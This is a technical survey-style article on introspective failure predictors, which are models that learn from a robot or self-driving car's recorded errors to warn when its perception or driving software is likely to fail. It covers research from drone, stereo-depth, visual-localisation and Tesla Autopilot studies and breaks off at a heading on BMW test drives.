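# Introspective failure prediction: models trained to anticipate a controller's own errors

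## What is an introspective failure predictor?

An introspective failure predictor is a model that monitors an automated system, called the controller, and estimates the chance that the controller is failing or will soon fail. Engineers train it on records of the controller's past errors. The controller may perceive, plan, steer or do all three. Examples include a drone's obstacle detector and the software that drives a car. The predictor only issues warnings, which a human driver or a backup routine must act on.

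On November 28, 2023, a Tesla Model Y running Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance software, struck and killed Johna Story, aged 71, on a highway between Flagstaff and Phoenix in Arizona. Story had got out to help direct traffic in sun glare after an earlier crash, according to *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese technology site's report on Tesla's later settlement with the family. In March 2026 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026), opened an engineering analysis of Tesla's "degradation detection system", a monitor that should detect when poor visibility is impairing the car and alert the driver in time to respond. NHTSA counted nine incidents, one of them fatal. Tesla has told the regulator that its newer software would have prevented three of the nine crashes, Newsday reported.

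In an older and much smaller example, Grimmett, Paul and colleagues trained five image classifiers to find traffic lights in video from a car driving through central Paris (*Knowing When We Don't Know*, 2013). On one image, all five labelled a real traffic light as background. Two were quite uncertain, but the other three put nearly all their probability on the wrong answer.

That difference matters because a cautious car acts on probabilities. Grimmett, Triebel and colleagues set out the reasoning in *Introspective Classification for Robot Perception* for a car that can either stop or go. For illustration, suppose that hitting an obstacle is 99 times as bad as stopping unnecessarily, and that the detector gives an obstacle probability p. Going has an expected loss of 99p and stopping has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the car should stop whenever p exceeds 1 percent. But cautious planning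 cannot make up for a detector that is wrongly certain. If the detector gives a real obstacle a probability of 0.2 percent, the car drives on, and it would do so even if hitting the obstacle were 400 times as bad as stopping unnecessarily.

### Definition and notation

Write x for the controller's input, such as a camera frame, f(x) for its output, and y for the correct output. An error measure ℓ gives the distance between f(x) and y. For a program that labels every pixel of an image, ℓ might be the share of pixels with the wrong label; for a classifier with two answers it is simply 0 or 1. Engineers then fix a limit τ and define a failure label:

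E = 1 if ℓ(f(x), y) > τ, and E = 0 otherwise.

The failure predictor g is a second model that estimates the probability of that label from the input:

g(x) ≈ P(E = 1 | x).

For advance warning, E is 1 if the error exceeds the limit at any time in the next few seconds, and g usually takes a short sequence of recent inputs instead of a single frame. The lead time is the time between a warning and the failure it predicts.

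To compute the error label E for training data, engineers need the correct answer y, or at least an observable outcome such as a human takeover. In use, the predictor g must work without y. E also depends on the controller f, so a frame that causes one controller to fail may be easy for another. It depends on the criterion for failure as well. For example, a car that mistakes a van for a truck has misidentified the vehicle but may still have avoided it.

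A yes-or-no label throws away the size of the error. Rabiee and Biswas (2023), in *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots*, therefore aim at the whole distribution φ of the error δ, given what the robot's sensors have recorded. When the error is a distance, the failure probability is the part of that distribution lying beyond the limit:

P(E = 1 | x) = ∫ φ(δ | x) dδ, taken over all δ with |δ| > τ.

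A robot with φ can distinguish a likely error of ten centimetres from one of ten metres, and can change τ without any retraining.

### Confidence, novelty and failure

People often confuse failure predictors with confidence scores and novelty detectors. A confidence score is the controller's own estimate of how likely its output is to be correct, such as the probability a classifier assigns to its top answer. A novelty detector flags inputs unlike the training data, whether or not the controller would fail on them. One common design is a network that learns to reconstruct its training images and flags any new image it reconstructs badly.

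A novelty detector, a confidence score and a failure predictor can disagree about the same frame. For example, suppose a car's training data include many late-afternoon drives, and a pedestrian steps out in front of a low sun. The frame resembles thousands of training frames, so the novelty detector does not flag it. The pedestrian detector misses the pedestrian and gives "road clear" a probability of 99 percent, so the confidence score does not flag the frame either. A failure predictor can still rate the frame as high risk if its training records include earlier misses in similar light.

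If a carnival float blocks the lane in good daylight, the novelty detector fires because nothing in the training data looks like it. The controller still detects a large solid object and brakes, which is all it had to do, so E = 0 and the correct risk estimate is low. Similarly, if the classifier divides its probability evenly between "van" and "truck" for the vehicle ahead, its confidence score is low, but the controller's braking is correct under either label.

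A novelty detector is sometimes a better alarm than a failure predictor. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network that learned to label street scenes from a dataset with no category for dogs. Any label it assigns to a dog on the road is wrong. If the error records contain no dogs either, the failure predictor has no examples of this error to learn from, but a novelty detector can still flag the dog as unfamiliar. Ferreira and colleagues accept that unfamiliar inputs are a real threat, but they point out that some are harmless and that familiar inputs can also be dangerous. They would judge any monitor by whether it catches wrong outputs.

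How bad can confidence scores be? Grimmett and colleagues tested the same five kinds of classifier on road signs in their 2013 work. They trained them to separate stop signs from signs prohibiting lorries, a task on which all five were close to perfect, and then presented five other types of sign, for which neither answer could be right. As their measure of uncertainty they used normalised entropy,

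H = − Σ pᵢ log_c pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of class i and c is the number of classes. H is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 when the classes share it equally. LogitBoost, a method that combines many simple decision rules, averaged between 0.007 and 0.021 on the unfamiliar signs. With two classes, an entropy of 0.02 corresponds to a probability of about 99.8 percent for one of them. The most uncertain method overall was a Gaussian process classifier, which averages over many models that fit the training data instead of choosing one, and it scored between 0.26 and 0.80. The advantage was uneven, though. On the sign where this classifier did worst, a support vector machine, which commits to a single boundary between the classes, was practically level with it.

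These classifiers are old, but more than a decade later Ferreira and colleagues still list overconfidence as a basic problem of neural networks in safety-critical perception, because a network can give wrong outputs with high confidence.

### Noise, missing knowledge and distribution shift

The glare and the dog illustrate two sources of error. Noise-driven (aleatoric) uncertainty comes from the data, either because the sensor is noisy or because it captures only part of the scene. Rabiee and Biswas give the examples of estimating depth in a shadowed part of a scene and classifying flowers that look alike. Knowledge-driven (epistemic) uncertainty comes from the model. A network trained only on outdoor scenes has not learned about living rooms. A stereo algorithm, which finds depth by matching points between two cameras, has a similar problem with a blank wall, which violates its assumption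 that there are points to match.

More or better training can reduce knowledge-driven uncertainty but not noise-driven uncertainty, so Rabiee and Biswas want robots to account for the noise-driven kind when they plan. Novelty detectors help little with this kind, because a noisy or ambiguous input may be familiar. A failure predictor can in principle cover both kinds, because the label E records that the controller erred, whatever the cause.

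The predictor's limits appear under distribution shift, when the conditions in use differ from those in the training data. Fog, snow and a faulty camera all cause it, and so do heavy winter coats for a pedestrian detector trained in summer. In the definition Ferreira and colleagues use, the inputs change while the relation between an input and its correct label stays the same. So for an unchanged controller, the true value of P(E = 1 | x) at any particular x also stays the same, but the car meets different values of x. The predictor must then produce estimates for inputs near which it has few or no recorded errors, and nothing in its training ensures that those estimates are right.

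### Why a second model might succeed where the first fails

One model can know when another is wrong without knowing the right answer, because judging that an input is difficult or ambiguous can be easier than interpreting it correctly. *Predicting Failures of Vision Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2014) and *Introspective Perception* (Daftry, Zeng and colleagues, 2016) both make this argument. Zhang and colleagues point out that no program can tell from a black-and-white photograph whether a shoe is red, but detecting that the photograph is black and white is trivial. *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (Kuhn, 2022) similarly argues that a driving system that cannot make the right decision may still be able to detect a wrong one.

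The training target also differs. Ordinary training teaches a classifier to predict correct labels, and most procedures do not explicitly require its confidence to match its chance of error. A failure predictor is trained to estimate that chance directly. Each case in which the controller was wrong despite a high confidence score becomes a training example with E = 1.

Zhang and colleagues anticipate the objection that if the errors are predictable, the engineers should have used the same information to improve the controller. This objection is strong for a controller with only two possible answers, because switching the answer whenever g puts the chance of error above one half would be right more often than wrong. A well-trained controller should leave no such cases, so the predictor can only find inputs on which the answer is close to a coin toss. With many possible answers, however, knowing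 that one is wrong does little to identify the right one. One of the robots that Zhang and colleagues studied assigns one of 8 labels to each pixel of a 320-by-240 image, which allows 8 to the power of 76,800 labellings, so ruling out one barely narrows the choice. Some vision programs also do not learn from data, and a predictor may use features of the whole image that would be hard to build into a controller working on small patches. The case for a second model therefore seems sound, at least for controllers with many possible outputs.

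The predictor may share the controller's blind spots, because it often reads the same sensors and learns from data gathered on the same drives. A second model can learn to recognise overexposure from its effect on the image, but a pedestrian who blends into a dark background may leave no trace for it to detect. Tesla began using its degradation detection system when it moved from cameras and radar to cameras alone, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*. Without radar, a car has one fewer independent way to discover that its cameras have missed something. The shared data cause a similar problem, since error records can include only conditions in which someone has already run the controller and noticed that it failed.

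### Measuring a predictor

Evaluators choose a threshold for g(x), above which the predictor warns, and then count the failures it catches and the false alarms it raises. Kuhn's predictor, for example, estimates whether an automated car is heading for a disengagement, when the system hands control to a human or a human takes it. With a lead time of seven seconds, it caught over 86 percent of failures at a false positive rate below 15 percent. For 100 driving sequences that end in a disengagement and 100 that do not, those rates mean roughly 86 correct warnings and 15 false alarms.

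| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 86 | 14 | 100 |
| No failure | 15 | 85 | 100 |

The miss rate is the share of failures that the predictor gives no warning of, here 14 out of 100. The false positive rate is the share of failure-free cases in which it gives a warning, here 15 out of 100. Each rate uses only one row of the table, so neither depends on how common failures are.

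A lower threshold catches more failures and raises more false alarms. To compare predictors without choosing a threshold, researchers use AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose three failures score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three successes score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The failure has the higher score in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. With a threshold of 0.5, this predictor misses one failure and gives one false alarm. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches the missed failure without adding a false alarm.

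AUROC measures only ranking. Halving every score in the example leaves it at 7/9, even though a predicted risk of 90 percent becomes 45 percent. That change could alter the behavior of a car that weighs the drawbacks of stopping against the harm of a collision.

### How robotics came to use the word "introspection"

Daftry and colleagues credit the idea of robot introspection to Morris's 2007 doctoral thesis, *Robotic Introspection for Exploration and Mapping of Subterranean Environments*. Morris worked with robots that explore mines and tunnels, some flooded or full of smoke, and argued that these robots must assess themselves as well as their surroundings. Morris's framework monitored the robot's computational state and used the result to make decisions. Morris describes this as the first introspection of its kind on a field robot.

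The phrase is slightly older. In *Robot Introspection through Learned Hidden Markov Models* (2006), Fox, Ghallab and colleagues used sensor recordings of a robot navigating indoors to learn a set of hidden behavioural states and the probability of moving from each state to the next. They explained that a robot could use such a model to foresee an undesired state and avoid it. This is close to failure prediction, although the model learned the robot's behaviour in general, without labelled failures.

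Between 2013 and 2016, Grimmett, Triebel and their Oxford colleagues used "introspection" more narrowly, to mean a property of the classifier itself. In *Driven Learning for Driving*, Triebel, Grimmett and colleagues (2013) describe an introspective classifier as one that moderates its predictions by an estimate of how well placed it is to make them, and they used that estimate to choose which images a human should label. Later work applied the approach to neural networks. In *Introspective Robot Perception using Smoothed Predictions from Bayesian Neural Networks*, Feng, Durner and colleagues (2021) sought better uncertainty estimates from networks that represent their weights as probability distributions. Rabiee and Biswas object that such networks are slow to train and hard to scale, and that the usual approximations multiply the computing time because the robot has to run several models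 or run one model several times.

Zhang and colleagues in 2014, followed by Daftry and colleagues in 2016, moved the estimate out of the controller and into a separate model that learns from recorded failures. The older name "introspective" remained, though it fits somewhat awkwardly because such a predictor can work from the raw input alone, without looking inside the controller. Zhang and colleagues covered only inputs that are familiar but difficult, while Daftry and colleagues also included unfamiliar ones.

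## How can a robot learn to predict the errors of its own perception?

Getting error labels is the hardest part of training a failure predictor. A robot's cameras produce tens of thousands of images an hour, but each label requires a correct answer to compare with the robot's output. In 2014, Zhang and colleagues used images that people had annotated. In 2016, Daftry and colleagues got the correct answers from a pair of extra cameras, and by 2023 Rabiee and Biswas had a general method for extracting correct answers from a robot's own logs.

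### Judging the image instead of the answer

Zhang and colleagues built a failure predictor called ALERT from images paired with the controller's accuracy on each one, such as the share of pixels it labelled correctly. They described each image by 14 general-purpose features, including colour, texture and the directions of lines, and trained a support vector machine on half of the images to predict the accuracy from those features. Once trained, ALERT can predict a failure before the controller runs, so a robot could save computing time by skipping frames that the controller would probably get wrong.

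ALERT used the same 14 features for controllers with little in common. Two controllers labelled pixels, another located vanishing points (where parallel lines in a photograph appear to meet), and another estimated how memorable a photograph is. ALERT gave low ratings to ground-robot frames with strong shadows or bad exposure, and to room photographs that cut off the ceiling and so hid one of the room's main directions.

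To measure how well this works, they plotted the controller's error against the share of inputs it declines. They sorted the test images by ALERT's rating, let the controller answer only the best-rated ones, and averaged the error over those answers. Suppose a controller makes errors of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30 centimetres on five images, or 10 on average. A perfect predictor declines the last image first, which halves the average error to 5. A predictor that declines images at random leaves it at 10 over many tries. ALERT's curves ran between these two limits, though the controller's own confidence score often did better. (The original plots can confuse a reader. Zhang and colleagues define their horizontal axis, the "declaration rate", as the share of images declined, but they compute it as the share answered.)

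They also scored the controller, giving it one point for a correct answer, minus half a point for a wrong one and nothing for declining. Answering therefore raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds one third. They set the standard for "correct" so that 65 percent of answers met it, and reported that ALERT could multiply the score by as much as seven. Those settings cannot produce such a gain, because answering everything scores 0.65 − 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.475 points per image and a perfect failure predictor would score 0.65, only 1.4 times as much. A sevenfold gain requires a controller that is right less than about 37 percent of the time, so perhaps the 65 percent was the share of wrong answers.

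Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues tested new conditions more directly. The controllers were attribute classifiers, which decide whether a picture shows, say, stripes or sunglasses. A failure was a wrong answer given with high confidence, meaning a probability below 0.25 or above 0.75. The team trained ALERT on categories that the classifiers had never seen, and tested it on yet other categories. A recognition program then ignored the attributes that ALERT flagged, on average 12 of 85 for animal pictures, and the program's accuracy rose on all four datasets. So training on errors from some unfamiliar categories helped with other unfamiliar categories, at least when both came from the same collection of photographs.

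### A drone that checks one camera against two

Daftry and colleagues wanted a warning system for a small drone in dense forest, but annotating hours of video by hand was not feasible. The drone navigated with one forward-facing camera. Its controller estimated distances from how the image changed as the drone moved, built a local three-dimensional map, and overlaid 78 five-metre candidate paths on it. The drone started along the best path and replanned as new images arrived.

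For the data-collection flights, Daftry and colleagues mounted a stereo camera pair next to the single camera. They treated the stereo depth map as the truth because the pair could measure depth without relying on the drone's motion. They used each map to classify the 78 paths as clear or blocked. The label y is the share of paths classified correctly using the single-camera map. If the two classifications differ for 13 paths, y = 65/78, or about 0.83.

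This label ignores errors that do not matter for flying, such as a wrong distance to a branch that no path comes near. But it weights all 78 paths equally, although the drone follows only one. A map that is wrong about a single path scores 77/78, or 0.99, even if that path leads into a tree. Because the planner selects paths that appear clear on the map, it is more likely than chance to choose one where the map is missing an obstacle.

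The training set had 50,000 images and the validation set had 10,000, taken at several sites with different tree densities and light, in summer and winter. Daftry and colleagues assigned each stretch of video entirely to one set or the other, because neighbouring frames are almost identical and a random split would have put near-copies of the training images into the validation set.

Their failure predictor is a neural network with two branches. One takes a single video frame, and the other takes optical flow, a record of how far each part of the picture has moved between consecutive frames. Motion matters because depth estimation from one camera fails when the drone turns on the spot, even though each frame may look good. A pure rotation shifts near and far objects alike, so it carries no information about distance. Each branch has five layers that detect visual patterns and two that combine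 them. A final layer merges the branches into one list of numbers, from which a support vector machine computes a score between 0 and 1. Because 50,000 images are few for such a network, they first trained the image branch on ordinary photographs and the motion branch on about 20,000 clips of people performing actions.

The label y rises with accuracy, but the score falls, so a high score means a likely failure. When the score exceeds 0.5, the drone abandons its plan and performs an emergency manoeuvre. It moves sideways, up or down for three seconds without turning, and resumes normal planning once the score has fallen. Moving without turning gives the depth estimator the change of viewpoint it needs, and a choice of directions helps the camera get away from glare. Daftry and colleagues designed these manoeuvres by hand for a few known failure types, chiefly sudden rotation and bad exposure.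 For other types, the drone may have no suitable response even when the predictor warns correctly. The drone also has to perform the manoeuvre when its map may be wrong.

In the flight tests the drone flew at 1.5 metres per second on a light tether, and an intervention meant that the pilot had to override the controller to prevent a crash. With the failure predictor, the drone averaged over 1,000 metres between interventions, or about 11 minutes of flight. It did markedly better than without the predictor, especially among dense trees. (The tree densities in the paper, one per 36 square metres for the sparse area and one per 144 for the dense one, must be the wrong way round.)

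These flights tested the predictor and the manoeuvres together. The number of correct alarms is unknown because the drone had no stereo map in flight to check the alarms against. Judging from the images, Daftry and colleagues attributed the alarms to overexposure, fast turns and unfamiliar scenes such as open ground. They also tested the predictor on recorded images with two other depth estimators, and it did clearly better than chance on both.

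### Labels from the robot's own logs

The drone's stereo pair is one example of the redundancy in a robot's logs, where several sensors each observe the same scene repeatedly. Rabiee and Biswas use this redundancy to collect samples of the error δ = x̂ − x, where x is the true value and x̂ is the controller's estimate. Their predictor estimates the distribution φ of this error. Because φ depends on the sensor input, the expected error can be small on a brick wall and large on a wet floor. Localisation software, by contrast, often assumes one fixed distribution for all measurements.

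Labels can come from comparing the robot's estimate x̂ with a better sensor's estimate x̂′. If x̂′ is close to the truth, x̂ − x̂′ approximates the error in x̂. A fleet operator could put expensive lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, on a few robots and use their logs to train a predictor for all the others. A slow but accurate program, run later on the recorded images, can also provide x̂′.

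The other source is the robot's own later estimates. A robot's estimate of where an object was ten seconds ago tends to improve as the robot sees the object from more positions, so the later estimate can stand in for the truth about the earlier one. With either source, Rabiee and Biswas train the predictor by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its output and the recorded errors. This divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

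### One label for stereo depth

For their depth experiment, they drove a small robot with a stereo pair and a Kinect, a camera that measures depth directly. Take one pixel in the left stereo image, showing a patch of wet floor. The stereo program puts that patch 1.8 metres away. To find the reference value, software converts the Kinect's readings into points in space around the robot, projects those points into the left stereo image, and looks up the one that lands on the same pixel. Suppose it lies 3.1 metres away. The error is

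e = 1.8 − 3.1 = −1.3 metres.

With a tolerance α of one metre, this is a failure. The negative sign means the stereo program reported something closer than it was, so the label is "false positive", a phantom obstacle. If the two distances were swapped, the label would be "false negative", a missed obstacle. The difference matters because a robot may stop for a phantom obstacle but drive into one it has missed.

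The failure predictor receives the small piece of image around the pixel and estimates the probability of each kind of error. Rabiee and Biswas turn these probabilities into a distribution by spreading each one evenly over the range of its errors. If the stereo program can measure distances up to R = 10 metres and the probability of a missed obstacle is 0.18, each metre of overestimation between α = 1 metre and R receives a probability of 0.18 / (10 − 1) = 0.02. This distribution is crude, but a network can learn it more easily than a smooth curve.

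The robot covered more than 1.4 kilometres indoors and outdoors and recorded about 120,000 frames. The predictor learned to anticipate errors such as the phantom obstacles produced by reflections in puddles. When Rabiee and Biswas grouped the predicted errors by the network's internal description of them, they found two main groups, one for reflections and glare and one for the dark stripes at the bottom of walls, although nobody had given the network either category.

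They repeated the experiment in a simulator with GA-Net, a neural network for stereo depth, and counted a pixel as a failure if its depth was off by more than one metre. The predictor's recall, normally the share of failures caught, was 0.87 in the simulated city where it had trained and 0.82 in a neighbourhood that was new to both networks. An alternative method that flagged almost no pixels still scored 0.50, which implies that the reported recall averages the recall for failures with the recall for correct pixels, and so somewhat overstates the predictor's performance. The predictor had a clearer advantage in speed, taking 17 milliseconds per image, while running three copies of GA-Net and comparing their outputs took 245.

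### One label for visual localisation

Rabiee and Biswas also built a predictor for ORB-SLAM, a widely used program that estimates a camera's path. ORB-SLAM picks distinctive points in each image, matches them from frame to frame, and finds the camera positions and three-dimensional map that best fit the matches. A bad match, for instance on the edge of a moving shadow, makes these estimates less accurate.

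Labeling one match starts from a map point whose position ORB-SLAM has estimated from several frames. The camera's position at the current frame is then used to calculate the pixel where the point should appear. If that pixel is (400, 250) but ORB-SLAM matched the point to (406, 258), the error is √(6² + 8²) = 10 pixels.

This method is circular because both the map point and the camera position come from the program under test. Rabiee and Biswas therefore checked statistically that the camera's movement agreed with the movement that a lidar-based program computed. So the label, which is supposed to be based on agreement over time, also depended on a second sensor.

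Matches cover only scattered pixels. A Gaussian process interpolates between them to give an expected error for the whole image, and the predictor trains only on regions where this interpolation is fairly certain. The predictor outputs a score c for every pixel, from 0 (reliable) to 1 (unreliable).

This score does not trigger an alarm. It changes how strongly each match can influence the solution. ORB-SLAM's penalty for a mismatch grows with the square of the error up to a limit θ, and more slowly beyond it. Rabiee and Biswas set

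θ = θ_max (1 − c) / (1 + c),

so a match with c = 0.5 has a third of the usual limit, and one with c = 1 has no influence at all. They tested the result on a campus, in a simulated city and on two public collections of recordings, EuRoC (from drones) and KITTI (from a car). A failure here means that ORB-SLAM found too few matches and lost track of its position.

| Test | Mean distance between failures, without → with predictor | Position error, without → with predictor |
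|---|---|---|
| Campus robot | 357 → 621 m | 9.2 → 5.9% |
| Simulated city | 313 → 450 m | 18.2 → 12.3% |
| EuRoC | failures on one recording, both versions | 5.6 → 4.7% |
| KITTI | no failures | 0.77 → 0.77% |

The predictor made no difference to position error on KITTI, where ORB-SLAM was already accurate to within one percent. On the campus recordings, which were harder because of glare, shadows, reflections and pedestrians, it increased the distance between failures by 74 percent. The position errors probably understate the benefit, because they leave out the stretches where a program had lost its position, and plain ORB-SLAM did so more often. On the other hand, the training and test drives covered the same kinds of places and weather. On two simulated drives with fast turns, the predictor made the program lose its position more often, because it discounted unreliable points on the asphalt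 and the turns left few others to replace them.

Rabiee and Biswas argue that the robot did not have to crash many times to learn to predict its errors. During training, points on the robot's own moving shadow often had large errors, but enough good points remained in view to keep the robot on track. The predictor learned from these harmless errors to discount the shadow, and this later prevented a serious failure when the shadow filled most of the image. The argument works well for failures that build up from small, frequent errors, but it doesn't apply to failures that come without them.

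### Finding missed cars through disagreement

A missed object is harder to label than a wrong distance, because the controller's output contains nothing to compare. In *Failing to Learn*, Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2018) found a way to label cars that a detector misses in camera images. If the detector finds a car in one frame, a tracking program can follow that patch of the image into the next frame. If the detector then reports nothing there, it may have missed the car. They made the same comparison between the left and right images of a stereo pair.

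Some of these disagreements are false alarms, for instance when the tracker drifts off or when only one camera can see a car. A second classifier separates the real misses from the false alarms, using clues such as the size and position of the patch and its overlap with other detections. Ramanagopal and colleagues trained the whole system on images from a video game and tested it on KITTI. With the best of three detectors, the comparison over time reached an average precision of 0.94, compared with 0.87 for flagging every disagreement. A score of 1 would mean that every real miss ranked above every false alarm.

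That score covers only the misses that caused a disagreement. The overlap between the two methods can be used to estimate how many caused none. The comparison over time flagged 1,335 misses on KITTI and the comparison between cameras flagged 1,509, with 493 in common. If the two methods worked independently and every flag were correct, this overlap would imply 1,335 × 1,509 / 493 ≈ 4,100 misses in all, about 1,700 of which neither method flagged. The real number could well be higher because, as Ramanagopal and colleagues acknowledge, neither comparison can reveal a car that the detector never detects in any frame.

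### Self-made error signals since 2025

Several recent systems estimate error within the perception software itself, without a separate predictor. In *Statistical Uncertainty Learning for Robust Visual-Inertial State Estimation* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2025), a localisation program adjusts the weight it gives each landmark as it runs. After every round of optimisation, it calculates the landmark's position separately from each view. The more these positions scatter, the less weight the landmark gets in the next round. On EuRoC this reduced position error by about 24 percent and rotation error by about 42 percent on average, compared with fixed settings. Unlike the predictor for ORB-SLAM, the method needs no training drives, but it can assess a landmark only after several views. *CoProU-VO* (2025) builds a similar estimate into a neural network that computes a camera's motion. The network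 learns without labels which parts of the image are unreliable, for example because something there is moving. It combines the uncertainty of two frames, where earlier methods used only one.

*Semantic and Feature Guided Uncertainty Quantification of Visual Localization for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wu and Campbell, 2025) still uses a separate error model, a small one trained for a car that finds its position by matching images. The model predicts a two-dimensional error distribution from the image features and the types of object in view. In recordings made in sunshine, at night and in snow, errors in bad light and weather did not follow the usual bell curve, and a mixture of several curves predicted them better. This supports Rabiee and Biswas's objection to fixed error distributions.

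Off-road robots now also use their own logs to improve perception directly. In *Adapting Monocular Depth Estimation in Novel Scenes* (2026), robots retrain a one-camera depth network while they explore, using lidar and their own motion as the reference. Cutting the lidar to 3 percent of its points, about 200 per image, raised the depth error by nearly 15 centimetres. Poor wheel odometry, which estimates distance travelled from the turning of the wheels, could also add errors to the training signal. *TravSUITE* (2026) describes an off-road system that builds its training data from the robot's experience without human annotation. A single network fills in missing parts of the map, estimates where the robot can drive, and gives an uncertainty for its estimates.

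*FLINT* (2026) compared four terrain models by driving a robot along the same route on the same day with each one. Two models trained on self-made labels outperformed one trained on human labels, although the human-labelled model had scored best on a standard offline benchmark. Each model had only one run, and the labels describe terrain rather than perception errors, but the result suggests that labels from the robot's own cameras and surroundings can be more useful than careful labels from elsewhere. Rabiee and Biswas's work rests on the same premise.

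*LFA* (2026) points to a shift in how errors are predicted for object detectors in cars, from comparing sensors, which requires extra sensors, to reading the detector's internal signals.

### Errors that all the sensors share

A comparison between two sensors measures the difference between their errors. If the controller's estimate is x + δ and the reference is x + δ′, then

x̂ − x̂′ = (x + δ) − (x + δ′) = δ − δ′.

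Subtracting one estimate from the other cancels the true value x and any error that δ and δ′ share. If both errors have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, the difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.9, the labels have only a fifth of the variance of the controller's error, and at 1 they have none.

For example, suppose a glass door stands two metres ahead of a robot, and both its stereo cameras and its depth camera measure the wall behind the door, at five metres. Both are wrong by three metres, but because they agree, the robot logs the measurement as correct. The predictor then trains on this frame as a success and learns that glass doors are safe, and more driving past glass doors reinforces this mistake.

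Agreement over time can mislead in the same way. *Confidently Lost* (Rajule, Neelamagam and Bera, 2026) shows this with MASt3R-SLAM, a mapping system in which a neural network estimates the geometry of a scene from two camera views. The system accepts a match between the views if the two estimates agree to within ten centimetres. About 93.5 percent of pixels passed this test on a pair of dark images, and 93.6 percent passed on two frames of pure noise, because the network produced the same false geometry for both views.

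On one dark recording of 1,605 frames, the system kept only seven for its map and reported no error. Across the dark recordings, 97 to 100 percent of the accepted matches were more than five pixels off, no better than random pairings, compared with at most 1.5 percent in good light. A stricter test, with a tolerance of two centimetres, did not help. The system kept a reasonable number of frames, but the map was still wrong by more than a metre in a room of about three metres by four.

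Rajule and colleagues compared two views within one network, but not to make training labels. Labels based on this kind of agreement would have marked the dark frames as successes. The lidar check that Rabiee and Biswas applied to ORB-SLAM would probably have caught the problem, since lidar emits its own light. Rajule and colleagues instead used the suspiciously high agreement in the dark as an alarm. A threshold of 0.65 on the share of agreeing pixels caught 9 of 11 failed runs and raised no false alarm in 55 working ones. However, they chose the threshold on those same runs, and a robot mapping correctly in another room scored 0.72, so each camera needs its own setting.

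Another way to catch errors that sensors share is to label by outcome, since a collision reveals an error even if every sensor on the robot made it. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) groups the image sequences that preceded a simulated robot's collisions in an office building. The groups included thin protruding objects, misjudged narrow gaps and featureless surfaces, and glass doors were among the causes. On a real robot, each such label requires a crash. A simulator avoids real crashes, but its labels are useful for glass only if simulated glass causes the same errors in simulated sensors that real glass causes in real ones.

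## How early can a self-driving car's handovers to a human be predicted?

Test drivers of automated cars usually take over before a collision, so a fleet can record failures of the whole driving system without crashing. Developers rarely publish such recordings. Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, did without takeovers and compared a driving network with a human instead. A human drove the car, and from the same video the network computed a steering-wheel angle and a speed. The network failed if either was too far from what the human did:

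E = 1 if |A − Â| ≥ T_A or |S − Ŝ| ≥ T_S, and E = 0 otherwise.

A and S are the human's steering angle and speed, Â and Ŝ are the network's, and T_A and T_S are the limits, which ranged from 5 degrees and 2 km/h to 10 degrees and 5 km/h. A second network then learned to predict whether E would be 1 at any time in the next two seconds.

Hecker and colleagues divided about 150,000 short sequences from Swiss roads into three equal parts. They trained the controller on one part and the failure predictor on another, and tested both on the third. The separation matters because a network makes unusually few errors on its own training data, so a predictor that learned from those errors would underestimate the risk elsewhere.

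To measure the benefit, they ranked the test scenes by predicted risk, assigned the riskiest ones to the human, and counted the failures in the rest. They reported that when the human did a quarter of the driving, safety improved by 19 percent under the strictest limits and 153.7 percent under the loosest, compared with calling on the human at regular intervals. The predictor also did better than a method that called on the human when the controller was most uncertain.

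The paper does not define the gain exactly, but the figures make sense as a comparison of the failures that remain. If the human drives a quarter of the time at regular intervals, about 75 of every 100 failures remain. On this reading, the predictor would leave 75/1.19 ≈ 63 under the strictest limits and 75/2.537 ≈ 30 under the loosest. The gain cannot mean additional failures avoided, because it reaches 349.9 percent when the human drives 40 percent of the time. Regular handovers would then avoid about 40 of every 100 failures, and the predictor would have to avoid 4.5 times as many, or 180.

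That is a large reduction, but the test involved no actual handovers. It treated each scene separately, as if a driver could take the wheel for one scene and release it for the next. The label is also only a rough measure of danger. Hecker and colleagues found that their controller failed more often at intersections, partly because it did not know the route. If the human turned left where the network would have gone straight, E was 1, although both choices may have been safe.

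### A second steering network beside Autopilot

*Arguing Machines* (Fridman, Ding and colleagues, 2017) used data on real takeovers from 420 hours of driving by 16 Teslas under the first version of Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. The data included 6,500 disengagements, some by the driver and some by Autopilot itself.

Fridman and colleagues trained a second network to steer, using video from periods when Autopilot was keeping the car in its lane rather than video of these disengagements. The network therefore learned to reproduce Autopilot's ordinary steering, and a large difference between its steering and Autopilot's suggested that something was unusual. To measure the difference, they capped both steering angles at 10 degrees to either side, divided them by 10, and added up the differences over the 30 video frames of one second. They flagged any second in which the total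 exceeded 10, which corresponds to an average disagreement of about 3.3 degrees.

This rule distinguished the periods around disengagements from other driving with 90.4 percent accuracy. The abstract presents this figure as the share of difficult disengagements that the system predicted, but the body of the paper calculates it from an equal mix of both kinds of period. A disengagement period ran from five seconds before the handover to one second after it. A human was already steering in that last second, so some of the successes may have come from detecting the human's correction. The threshold of 10 was also the one that gave the lowest error on the same data.

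Fridman and colleagues then installed the system in a Tesla Model S, where it displayed a warning within 200 milliseconds of the camera image. They reported that it gave useful warnings in a demonstration during an evening rush hour, but they gave no count of misses or false alarms.

### Six months of BMW test drives

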